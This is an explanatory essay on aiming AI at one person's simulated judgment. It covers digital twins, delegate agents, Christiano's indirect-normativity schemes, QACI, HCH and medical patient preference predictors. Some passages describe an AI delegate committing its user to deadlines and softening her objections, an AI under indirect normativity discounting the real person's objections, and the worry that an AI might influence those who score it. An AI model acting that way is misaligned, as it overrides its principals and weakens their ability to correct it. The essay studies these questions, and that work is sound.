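# Aligning an AI to one person's simulated judgment: the arguments and the risks

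## What it means to aim an AI at one person's judgment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Discussions of it often refer to humanity as a whole, but an AI can also take its direction from one person. Researchers use language models to build copies of individual survey respondents, and companies market personalised "AI selves" as extensions of their users. A few theorists have suggested that a very powerful AI should pursue whatever one simulated person would endorse after long thought. The stakes in these cases are very different, but they all raise the question of whether it is safe to aim an AI at one person's judgment, or at a machine's copy of it.

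### Alignment targets and simulated judgments

An alignment target is whatever an AI's builders design it to serve or satisfy, such as a person's instructions, a person's values or a group's decision. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), which describes a way to gather values from a whole population, uses the term in a narrower engineering sense, for a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, the score that training pushes a model to increase. In either sense, calling a system "aligned" tells us little until someone has named the target. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that "human values" does not name a target, because values vary between people and groups, conflict with one another and change over time.

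Choosing a single person as the target narrows the problem but leaves open what the AI should follow, because a person's instructions, preferences and considered values can support different decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asks whether an AI should do what its user intends or what is good for the user, and what it should do when the user lacks important information, reasons badly or tries to involve it in harming someone.

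One common answer is intent alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is aligned in this sense if it aims to carry out its user's wishes. An assistant that misreads its user is still intent-aligned if it is doing its best to follow her. The definition also doesn't limit what the user can wish for, and her wishes may be bad for other people.

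An AI that tries to do what someone wants needs a way to find out what that is. It can ask the person or, when asking is slow, expensive or impossible, rely on a simulated judgment. This is a model's prediction of what that particular person would decide or approve, used in place of their own answer.

### Ana and the ward

Suppose Ana directs a hospital and must decide whether to close one of its wards. The ward loses money, the hospital cannot find enough nurses for it, and the nearest alternative for its patients is an hour's drive away. An AI built around Ana could play three different roles in this decision.

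The AI could be Ana's digital twin, a model of one real person. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, define the twin's task as answering new questions as that person would. If the hospital's board asked Ana's twin whether she would close the ward, the twin might predict that she would, but it would not close the ward itself. The person modelled need not use the twin. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, imagine a patient called Diego whose clinic models him from therapy transcripts, questionnaires and sleep data, and tests changes to his treatment on the model before trying them on him.

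It could instead be a delegate agent, which acts for her. Ana's delegate reads the figures, works out that she would close the ward, and sends the order. A delegate may contain a twin, or it may just follow written rules. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction between a personal work agent, which moves a user's unfinished goals forward between requests, and a human digital twin, which represents how one particular person weighs evidence. It gives Claude Duet, an experimental service released in October 2026, as an example of a personal work agent because it continues delegated tasks while the user is away and notifies the user when something needs a decision.

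How much a delegate matters depends on its authority. Bonagiri and colleagues propose a scale on which a low-authority system can only suggest, a medium-authority one can carry out bounded tasks such as booking appointments, and a high-authority one can commit the person to decisions, spend money or disclose information. In their invented example, an AI version of Maya, a team lead, drafts replies and attends minor meetings for her. It also commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly. Her colleagues may take all of this as her own judgment.

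In the remaining role, a simulated Ana defines what the AI is for. The AI's builders specify a process in which the simulated Ana gets years to think and whatever knowledge she asks for, and whatever she concludes becomes the AI's goal. This approach, in which designers define a goal as the result of a process of reflection instead of writing it down, is called indirect normativity. Ana's idealised judgment is what she would judge with more knowledge, more time and better conditions for thinking. The AI would estimate what she would conclude after those years of thought, about the ward and everything else within its power, and act on that, giving little weight to what she actually decides about the ward on Tuesday.

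Ana can read her twin's prediction and disagree with it. She can cancel her delegate's order if she notices in time. But if an AI has adopted the simulated Ana's conclusions as its goal, it gives the real Ana's objections only as much weight as those conclusions require.

### Building a twin from a language model

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can produce the answers of a plausible hospital director without further help, but it must be given information about Ana to produce hers.

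Builders start by collecting information about the person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The interviewer used fixed prompts, such as asking for the person's life story, and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. The same people then completed the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality inventory, and played economic games for real money. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 people 500 questions without an interview, covering personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to risk, among other topics.

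The material can also come from records that already exist. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from a German household survey with more than 900 questions and answers per respondent in a single year, and *InterviewSim* (2026) draws on archived public interviews with real people. Someone could therefore build a rough twin of Ana from her press interviews without telling her. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "shadow twin" for a model built without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent.

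Next, the builders hold back some answers for a test. Toubia and colleagues split each person's record into three files. One describes the person to the model, one contains the person's real answers to the test questions, and one contains the person's answers when asked the same questions in a later wave. The separation has to be strict or the test means little. Park and colleagues also removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, so that the model could not copy answers from the transcript.

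The information then has to reach the model, and there are several routes:

- **The whole record in the prompt.** The prompt is the text a model receives before it responds. Park and colleagues put the transcript and survey answers there, with an instruction to imitate the person. The twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) each received about 128,000 characters of their human counterpart's answers. The model itself does not change; it only has more to read.
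- **A condensed profile.** Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had one model condense each survey record into three parts (the person's background, how the person makes decisions, and what the person values) and gave this profile to a second model. Most of the modest gain in accuracy came from the part on values.
- **Retrieval.** The program looks up the earlier answers most relevant to the new question and adds them to the prompt. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) compares two ways of finding them, one by shared words and one by similarity of meaning.
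- **Fine-tuning.** Further training changes the model's internal settings. Park and colleagues trained an open model on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions, then tried it on participants it had not seen. In this design the training teaches the model how people's accounts of themselves relate to their answers in general, and the individual still comes in through the prompt.

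Finally, someone asks the twin a new question. The prompt gives the question and the permitted answers, the model picks one, and a program compares it with the real person's answer. Questions can also include images or video, as in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), where the twins responded to pictures of mailers and to video commercials. On the General Social Survey, the best of Park and colleagues' prompted twins gave the person's own answer 72.8% of the time, while the people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks.

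Park and colleagues identify at least two ways that twins made from interviews produce their answers. Sometimes the model finds the answer in the transcript, in a passage about something else. At other times it infers the answer. For example, if a participant mentions being in full-time education but doesn't say whether they have a boss, the model can infer that they are unlikely to have one. The interviews stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

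That leaves many questions that the model must answer using what it has learned about people in general. If Ana's interview covers her childhood, her politics and her years as a nurse but never mentions closing a ward, her twin will still answer the question about the ward, partly from what the model has learned about other hospital directors. Kinzinger and Hartmann accept this as unavoidable and describe every twin as a "lossy representation" that leaves out something about the person by design.

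### Three sources of error

Suppose the twin predicts that Ana would close the ward, and the hospital closes it. This could go wrong in three ways.

The copy may judge differently from the real Ana, who would have kept the ward open given the same facts. The model may have filled a gap with a stereotype or drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate data. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a system that correctly predicts someone's late replies but attributes them to poor conscientiousness, when the person is busy caring for a relative. A mismatch between copy and person is the easiest kind of error to measure. Fidelity is how closely a simulation's answers match those of the person it copies. It is usually judged against test-retest consistency, which is how closely the person's answers match her own earlier answers to the same questions.

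A second possibility is that the copy is accurate but captures Ana in an unrepresentative state, such as stress, fear, fatigue or anger, that changes what she decides. Ana may have given her interview during a budget crisis, after three nights of poor sleep. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that a twin built from workplace emails learns from text written under time pressure and to superiors, and that a fixed snapshot becomes outdated as the person changes. A fidelity score may not reveal these problems. If Ana gives the interview and the test answers in the same bad week, a twin that reproduces her exhaustion will score well. The simulation could also create an unusual state of its own, because the real Ana has never spent years thinking inside a computer.

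Even if the copy is accurate and Ana was rested and calm, her own values may be a poor guide for everyone affected. She might care a great deal about the hospital's deficit and little about an hour's drive for patients without cars, and a more accurate copy of her would not help those patients. Xu and colleagues note that a faithful prediction can reproduce the person's mistake, so they want developers to report agreement with the person separately from the quality of the work. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) borrows a term from economics and calls the humans whose interests an AI might serve its principals. LaCroix argues that a system can perform almost perfectly and transparently and still be misaligned, because it serves one group of principals at the expense of others.

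Großmann divides the difficulty of specifying a target similarly, into a normative problem (what the target should be), an epistemic problem (what people want and what actions will lead to) and a dynamic problem (the target changes). The match is only loose, because a bad night is a much smaller change than a shift in someone's values over a decade, and Ana can be wrong about the consequences of a closure even if her values are excellent. The dynamic problem adds the complication that an AI can itself change the preferences it is supposed to follow. If Ana reads her twin's predictions every week, she may start to defer to them, and the twin's fidelity would then rise because her judgment had moved towards its predictions.

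How much each error matters depends on the role. If a board only wants to know what Ana will do, her poor values don't count as an error in the twin, because a good forecast has to include her mistakes. A delegate that sends orders passes those mistakes on to patients, much as Ana herself would, though perhaps faster and with fewer people able to question them. If an AI takes its goal from years of simulated reflection, all three errors matter, and the simulation can't be tested in the usual way, against held-back answers from the real Ana, because she has not done those years of thinking.

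### Three positions

People who have thought about these systems disagree about which errors anyone can control. Some think one simulated person, given enough time and good conditions for reflection, could supply an acceptable goal even for a very powerful AI, and Christiano has proposed a scheme of this kind. Others support AI stand-ins for everyday decisions, as long as their authority is limited and the real person can overrule them. Opponents of both approaches object to relying on any single person, however good the copy, and want a group or a fair collective process to set the goal.

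## The case for using one simulated person as an AI's goal

Theorists who would aim a powerful AI at one simulated person start by arguing that the obvious alternative, writing down human values, is difficult. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommend theories that define good outcomes by what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

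If Ana's hospital gave an AI the written goal of reducing deaths on its wards, the AI could succeed by turning away the sickest patients. If the managers added a rule about admissions, the AI could send dying patients home early. Ana would see at once that both results were wrong, but she couldn't have listed every such mistake beforehand. People often recognise a bad outcome they wouldn't have thought to rule out, so designers might do better to define the goal in terms of someone's judgment.

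### Defining a goal by what someone would conclude

Christiano gives a short version of this argument in *Indirect decision theory*. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible world a number for how good it is. Christiano thinks one could probably describe his preferences, but it is unlikely to be simple and he doesn't know what it is. He therefore defines it indirectly:

*U(w)* = how good he would judge world *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

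Here *w* is a complete way the world could turn out. Nobody knows the value of *U(w)* for any world, so an AI with this goal has to act on estimates. Suppose Ana takes Christiano's place, and her AI must choose between closing the ward and keeping it open. The AI estimates a 60% chance that Ana, after reflection, would rate the world with the closure at 0.8, and a 40% chance that she would rate it at 0.1. The expected rating is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. If the AI is confident that she would rate the other world at 0.6, it keeps the ward open. Because it is uncertain about her conclusions, the AI avoids an option she might come to regard as terrible. But if the higher possible rating for the closure were 1.0 instead of 0.8, the expected rating would be 0.64 and the AI would close the ward, so this caution is reliable only if the AI's estimates are accurate.

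Christiano also offers a version, *U′(a)*, that scores actions the AI could take rather than worlds. Judging a world is so complicated that a person might have to think for a very long time, and become someone very different along the way. Actions are more familiar, and the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI, because a consequence that the AI can't foresee can't affect its choice. Christiano admits that this "feels like a bit of a cheat". He also doubts that a superintelligent AI would simply score its options one by one, so it is unclear how *U′* would shape the system's design.

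Language models have weakened one reason for wanting such definitions, since they usually interpret plain English requests with some common sense. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that this advantage will not last. It forecasts that future AIs will get their behaviour from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and that programmers will write the reward in code. AIs would then fail once again by following their specifications too literally. Even an AI that reads English well needs to know whose considered judgment a request refers to and what conditions of reflection count as ideal.

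### Why one person might be enough

Those who think one person could be enough point out that she only has to start the reflection and can bring in others. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a short summary of his 2012 proposal with replies to readers, Christiano suggests that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by creating a pleasant place to work and a community to work with. The community could include copies of herself, emulations of other people (working models of their brains), or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. A simulated Ana who knew little about moral philosophy, or about living an hour from a hospital without a car, could consult people who knew more.

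The simulated person needs enough sense to realise that she should seek help. One reader objected that a village fool would fail, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would not. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano argues that extra help would do little good for a four-year-old with a question about political economy, because the child would not think to ask how to approach it. An adult would, and Christiano sees "a good chance" that adults are above the threshold at which more thinking leads to good answers.

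His clearest evidence comes from chess and mathematics, where an adult who could break a problem into enough steps would eventually solve it. Moral questions have no equivalent of checkmate to show that the process has worked. The threshold also concerns only competence, so Ana may pass it and still have poor values.

Christiano's other reason is that if an AI catastrophe is close, people might not have time to settle moral philosophy first. He thinks they could concentrate on avoiding disaster and leave as much of the philosophy as possible to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

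### Christiano's 2012 formalisation

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned the idea into a mathematically precise goal. It uses a description of one person's brain, *H*, and an idealised computer, *T*. The AI's goal, *U*, is the result of letting *H* use *T*.

If Ana is the person, the AI's builders first collect a large amount of neuroimaging data from her. The definition of *H* then refers to a search through possible programs for one that explains the data. *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano's retrospective on the proposal, describes the same step in terms of behaviour, as putting a person in a box, observing what goes in and what comes out, and taking the simplest model that fits. No real computer could finish such a search, but a definition only has to specify which program is meant. Similarly, "the 10<sup>100</sup>th prime number" specifies a single number,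 even though nobody has calculated it.

However, the simplest program may not be a model of Ana. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. If the universe follows short, fixed laws, the shortest program that reproduces Ana's behaviour might simulate the whole universe and then read off what she does. Such a program would contain no separate model of Ana that anyone could move to a new setting.

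If the search does find Ana, the definition places her simulation at a terminal connected to *T*, a computer with no limit on its memory or running time. Mathematically, *T* could be a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) or a version of Python with unlimited memory. She can write programs, see their results, and build the surroundings and the community described above. One badly written program could run forever and leave her waiting. A limit of a million years per program would prevent that, but Christiano wants her to be able to run computations of any length eventually, so she can't be fully protected from this risk.

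When the simulated Ana and her colleagues finish, they return a single number, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. *H* and *T* are fixed, so the AI can't change the result of the calculation, but the result can still depend on how the AI behaves because the simulated people can simulate our world with the AI in it and watch what it does. They return a high number if it treats people well and a low one if it is careless. They could even reserve high numbers for an AI that replaces itself with a different kind of system. Readers soon asked whether an AI might learn to influence the people who choose the number.

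The AI only needs to form reasonable beliefs about the simulation's result, without running it. People can already predict, without simulating Ana for a century, that she would give a low score to an AI that tortured people. Christiano argues that an AI capable of any reasoning we can do would reach the same conclusion and avoid torture from the start. Developers could therefore give this goal to an AI that starts on modest hardware and improves over time.

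One reader challenged this step with a thought experiment in which the definition contains a cryptographic hash of Ana's brain data instead of the data itself. A hash is a short code that someone can compute from the data but can't practically reverse. People could still tell that *U* would score torture badly because they know the hash came from a human, but an AI with only the formula could not. Christiano replied that the AI could notice how well humans predict one another and borrow their methods, or ask them. The reader doubted that an early AI could do either, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally for it. Current language models lend Christiano's reply some support because they learn a great deal about people from text, but such a model would still have to recognise that a formula about brain scans refers to a human like those it has read about.

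Christiano claims that, to his knowledge, the construction was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" standard, meaning that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without restrictions. He does not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In his summary for other researchers, he says that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise proposal lets critics state their objections precisely too.

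One critic worried that the AI might consume enormous resources working out what number the simulated people would return. Another pointed out that the AI would start with no understanding of human values and might do great damage before it gained any. A third asked what would happen if people's real values are partly selfish. The simulated Ana would then have reason to make the AI serve her and her simulated colleagues, and the Ana who was scanned would get nothing. Christiano expected that people who discovered they were hypothetical would change their views about how much hypothetical people matter.

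### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), keeps the goal of following one person's reflection but identifies the person using two computer files and the real time between them, rather than including a model of a brain in the definition as the 2012 scheme does. Leake works on QACI at Orthogonal, a research organisation that tries to state goals for AI as exact mathematics.

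Before the AI starts, a computer generates a very large file of random data, called the question, and shows it to the user. The user spends a set period, such as a day, in front of the computer and then saves a second file, the answer. The random data serve only as an address, because a random file this large is extremely unlikely to occur anywhere else. The AI's goal then depends on a counterfactual, namely what the answer file would have contained if the question file had contained something else.

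To make this exact, Leake and Persson must define what it means to find a file in the physical world and replace it. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, they start with a range of hypotheses about how the universe began and how it develops. Within each hypothesis, they consider pairs of functions. The first function splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second puts the world back together with a different file in the same place. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* calls this splitting "carving".

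Simple, fast functions count for more than complicated, slow ones. Otherwise, an elaborate enough function could "find" the file in any arrangement of atoms. Leake and Persson also give more weight to altered worlds that share most of their past with the real one. Two further records help fix the date, one made before the question file and one made after it but before the AI starts. If the file turns up in several places, the definition favours the earliest match, so that an attacker can't easily take over the search by planting copies later.

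The AI therefore doesn't have to recognise Ana from a description. It finds the file and identifies Ana as whoever was sitting in front of it. For example, a query might begin on 3 March, when Ana sits in an office from nine until five with the random file on her screen and saves an answer at the end of the day. The AI starts months later, and can close the ward, keep it open, or keep it open for a year while the hospital arranges transport to the next ward.

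1. In its model of the past, the AI finds the moment when the random file appeared on Ana's screen.
2. It replaces the file with a real question. Leake and Persson's example is a request for a good scoring of actions, which they pad with zeros to the length of the original file.
3. It predicts the day that would have followed. Ana knows how the scheme works and starts on the problem, but by five she hasn't solved it. She doesn't have to, because the AI reads her answer as mathematics, and the mathematics can include another query. She saves her notes with an instruction to run the day again, using the notes as the question.
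4. The next Ana sits down at nine on the same 3 March with no memory of having done this before. She reads the notes, improves them and passes them on. The chain can continue for thousands of days.
5. Eventually one Ana saves a formula that gives every action a score between 0 and 1. It gives 0.3 to closing the ward, 0.5 to keeping it open and 0.8 to the year's delay with new transport, so the AI chooses the delay.

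As in the 2012 scheme, the AI can estimate where the chain would end without simulating each day in detail, and it could improve the estimate by reading Ana's emails or interviewing her. It also can't be certain which universe it is in or whether it has found the right file, so it combines the scores from all the candidate universes and files. Leake and Persson suggest either a plain average or a bargaining rule that would make threats between scoring functions harder, but they are not sure which to use.

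Each answer file includes a signature computed from the question and the answer. Leake and Persson want this calculation to require so much computing that neither the functions that search for the file nor the AI could perform it. An answer with a valid signature would then have to come from the day itself.

Working from a past day prevents the AI from threatening or flattering the Ana who lived it, because the real 3 March is over. The AI could still predict her wrongly. She also spends each simulated day in an ordinary office, which is less strange than decades alone with an infinite computer. But every day in the chain begins with Ana in the same condition, so if she had slept badly on 2 March, each of the thousands of Anas would start work tired.

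### Many short-lived copies

Christiano's later idea, HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), avoids the long chain by dividing the work. *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person with a machine that answers questions exactly as she would. The person it imitates has the same kind of machine, and so on without end.

HCH divides the question about the ward among copies of Ana, so nobody has to think about it for years. Ana has a few days to answer. She asks the machine how patients without cars would reach the next hospital, whether higher pay would attract nurses, and what she has failed to consider. A separate copy of Ana spends a few days on each question and can ask questions of its own. Christiano illustrates the method with chess. To find out whether white can win from a given position, the person asks about each position white could move to, and copies do the same until they reach checkmate.

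*Implementing our considered judgment* gives the mathematical version. Let *J* be a function that answers questions, and let *R<sub>J</sub>* be the answers the person gives after a few days' work with *J* to help. If *J* = *R<sub>J</sub>*, more reflection of this kind wouldn't change the answers, and Christiano calls *J* the person's considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such *J* exists, provided its answers can be partly random. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the answers are good. Christiano describes a *J* that satisfies the equation by answering every question with the same "virus", a text that leads whoever reads it to give it as their own answer.

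He thinks an outcome that extreme is unlikely, since people can answer some questions directly and would not replace those answers with a virus. A persuasive mistake could still spread from one copy to many others. He proposes having copies check each step in great detail, which works only if checking removes errors faster than it adds them.

Short working periods make a copy easier to test, because the real Ana can spend a few days on one of the smaller questions herself. Christiano's design sends about 1% of questions to the real person and predicts her answers to the rest, so her real answers keep correcting the predictor. Christiano would train the predictor on the kind of questions that the system actually receives, because almost every random string of text is gibberish. A predictor trained on random strings could get 99.999% of them right and still fail on every question that anyone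 would ask. Even if the copy answered the smaller questions well, thousands of its answers might not combine into a sound decision.

### What has to go right

The three constructions make different demands on the copy and on the reflection that follows.

| Construction | What the model of the person must get right | What the thinking must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 formalisation | The simplest program that fits the data models the person alone, and stays accurate in a setting she has never experienced | She and the people she brings in reach good conclusions, however long they take |
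| QACI | The AI finds the right file in the right past, and replacing it leaves the rest of the day intact | A chain of single days, linked only by written notes, solves problems that one day cannot |
| HCH | Each copy answers as the person would after a few days with the same help | Hard questions divide into manageable ones, and errors do not spread |

These proposals also need an AI that pursues the goal its builders define. Leake and Persson treat this as a separate problem, and in their mathematics they assume a program that takes a scoring function and looks for an action with a high expected score. Christiano's account of considered judgment likewise assumes a very accurate predictor. Developers shape today's language models with examples and rewards, which gives them no reliable way to make a formula the model's goal.

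None of these write-ups describes a working system. In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano says that other methods have mostly superseded the boxed-person part of the 2012 scheme, and that the box was never really necessary. He puts more weight on the other part, working out what a person would do in a favourable environment. He calls HCH the best precise model so far of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also "pretty problematic". Practical versions would replace the perfect imitation with a real prediction algorithm, a reinforcement learner or a prediction market, and he doesn't know whether the resulting system would be as capable as the component it uses. If the person is more guarded, the system can do less but is more likely to reflect her interests.

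Leake and Persson believed that their formalisation contained most of the critical details of QACI. *The formal goal is a pointer* raises two problems outside the formula: how the AI avoids a catastrophic mistake while it is still too weak to understand its goal, and how to ensure that the person in the interval has the right values. It notes that Leake had also recognised the first problem, but reports finding no apparent solution in Leake's research index, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*.

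In a comment on *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, a supporter of QACI accepts that the AI's goal depends on the person chosen. The supporter says the scheme was always intended to give the user the power to carry out her own values. If the people in the interval really wanted as many diamonds as possible, the AI would make diamonds.

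## The case for AI stand-ins with limited authority

Christiano's and Leake's schemes would let one person's conclusions govern everything a powerful AI does. Others defend a much smaller role for an AI that follows one person. They accept it when the decision is that person's to make, the AI has permission to do only a few things, and the person can correct it.

In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought alignment researchers tended to picture an AI serving either one user, such as the passenger in a self-driving car, or all of humanity, although many real uses lie between the two. A household robot might serve two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and their interests would often conflict. One reader, whom Miller addresses as Charlie, replied that in the near term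 it is "actually totally fine" to align a modest AI with whoever bought it, for example to help run traffic lights. Charlie was more worried about an AI that a research lab doesn't need to sell and builds because it knows the AI will have a huge impact on the future.

Even a weak AI that controls traffic lights would impose its buyer's preferences on everyone who uses the road, so Charlie's reply can't rely on weakness alone. Miller's household robot could reasonably follow the grandparent's wishes about breakfast, but it would need some other basis for deciding who gets the car. The case for following one person is clearest when the consequences fall almost entirely on that person, and medicine already has rules for such decisions.

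### Deciding as a patient would have decided

Doctors normally need a competent adult's agreement before they treat her. If she can no longer decide, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for her. In many countries the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question (what would she decide in these circumstances if she were able to?) and a moral claim (that this is the right decision to make). The main alternative is the "best interests" standard, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes as choosing whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being.

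*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. The lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no advance directive (instructions for her care in case she lost capacity), and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

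Relatives often guess wrong about what a patient would want. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, combined 16 studies that mostly asked patients and their surrogates the same hypothetical questions. The surrogates gave the patient's answer 68% of the time. Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Both can probably be true, because questions that nearly everyone answers the same way raise the average. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very distressing. Patients may value their family's involvement less once they learn that surrogates often don't know what the patient wants. In one study that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% still gave it priority after learning this.

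*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of using a computer to help with these guesses to 2007, and the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about hypothetical treatments to learn how their answers vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion. A statistical model could then estimate what an incapacitated patient would want without using any of her personal writing. Critics objected that even a correct estimate respects the patient's autonomy poorly, because it relies on what similar people want and ignores her own reasons.

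Earp and colleagues responded with the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. Its builders would fine-tune a language model on text by or about the patient, which could include emails, health records and transcripts of conversations with her doctors. While still well, she could also answer a questionnaire about treatment, or play a game that makes her trade one value against another. If she had already lost capacity, relatives could answer questions about her. The builders could give the most relevant material more weight by repeating it during training.

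The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to make the decision (including how much to involve her family), and how strong and certain these preferences are. A population model might predict that most women of S's age and background would refuse continued feeding, while a P4 trained on S's own writing might predict that she would want it.

### Objections to the P4

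The proposal drew fifteen responses in the *American Journal of Bioethics* and a detailed critique in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply to these and other published critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

Some critics say that a machine can't respect a patient's autonomy because it doesn't understand her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If a grandfather told his family that he would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovery, they could respect his wish without knowing why he held it. This answer works well when he has stated the wish, but the reasons matter more when the model has to infer it, because they help the family judge whether the inference fits his situation.

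Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues against fine-tuning a model on a patient's records to predict her preferences. If the records contain evidence of those preferences, the family should read it directly, because fine-tuning removes context, such as the fact that a remark was a joke made ten years ago. If the records contain no such evidence, the model relies on patterns from the general population and presents them in the patient's own style, so the family may mistake a generic guess for her own view. Marchegiani would instead build a "retriever" that searches the records and shows the patient's statements word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. Relatives and doctors would then weigh them.

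If S had once told a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family would learn more from that remark than from a prediction. The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is hundreds of remarks about independence, faith and illness, none of which settles the question alone. Someone has to combine them, and the surrogates' record suggests that relatives could use help. There may be many such cases. In Park and colleagues' interviews, indirect evidence for an answer was about four times as common as a direct statement of it. A predictor could also cite the passages behind its answer, but people would have to check those citations, since language models sometimes invent sources.

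The worry about generic guesses has some experimental support. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models examples of one person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney, then asked the models to predict that person's other choices. The examples hardly improved the predictions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples predicted 82.4% of choices when people had to pick a patient and 76.1% when they could also express indecision, so the examples contained much information about the person that the language models failed to use. But the researchers put the examples in the prompt, so the result doesn't show how a fine-tuned P4 would do.

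Other critics would rather spend the money on persuading people to write advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of such campaigns have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences medical decisions at the end of life. They also welcome the suggestion that a P4 could draft a directive while the person is still well, which she could then edit or approve. This version of the P4 best fits the argument for limited authority, because the person herself corrects the prediction. She can't object to the model once she is unconscious, which is when it is most useful.

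### Choosing what to predict

An unconscious patient can't confirm a model's prediction, so researchers test these models on healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions. But some people change their minds when they become ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients' preferences changed unpredictably.

Even with a perfect test, the builders would have to decide what counts as a correct answer. A group that set out to build a resuscitation predictor describes this problem on a BMJ blog. They could train the predictor on the resuscitation instruction in each patient's record, or on the instruction the patient would have wanted. These can differ if a doctor never asked the patient or the patient misunderstood.

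The philosopher Schwan similarly asked whether the P4 should predict what the patient would choose or what best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favour her values. They don't want a P4 to refuse an intravenous drug because a morbid fear of needles would have stopped the patient from consenting. That seems humane, but the P4 would then estimate an idealised judgment, with her fears and weaknesses of will removed, instead of reporting a simulated one. Somebody would have to decide which of her reactions count as weaknesses. A P4 that worked as its designers intended could also fail a test against the answers she actually gives.

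### Trials and prototypes

Two of the P4's critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, helped to build the first working predictor of this general kind. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, a second used information that health records usually contain, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted the participants' choices more accurately than their own partners did. The best accuracy was 70.6%, only slightly above the 68% in the 2006 review, although the two figures come from different questions. None of the models was a language model trained on a person's writing.

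Earp and colleagues hope for something closer to 85%, a figure they take from an early version of Park and colleagues' study of interview-based twins. But that figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. If people are 80% consistent, a twin that scores 85% would match only about 68% of their answers (0.85 × 0.80). The study's questions were also about social attitudes, not medical treatment.

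The National University of Singapore is developing a P4 as a "co-pilot" for patients who can still take part in decisions. It uses their responses to a series of scenarios to learn how they weigh longevity, comfort, independence and being a burden to others. It then suggests a treatment, shows which values led to the suggestion, and points out where the patient's answers conflict. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. The university's project page doesn't give the number of participants or explain how agreement was measured, so the figure is hard to compare with the Swiss one.

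According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, a project using patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, has a more modest aim. Ahmad, the project's researcher, hopes for models that correctly predict patients' preferences about two-thirds of the time, roughly as well as the surrogates in the 2006 review. Ahmad can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and recovers enough to answer, so predictions can't be checked for the patients for whom a mistake would matter most.

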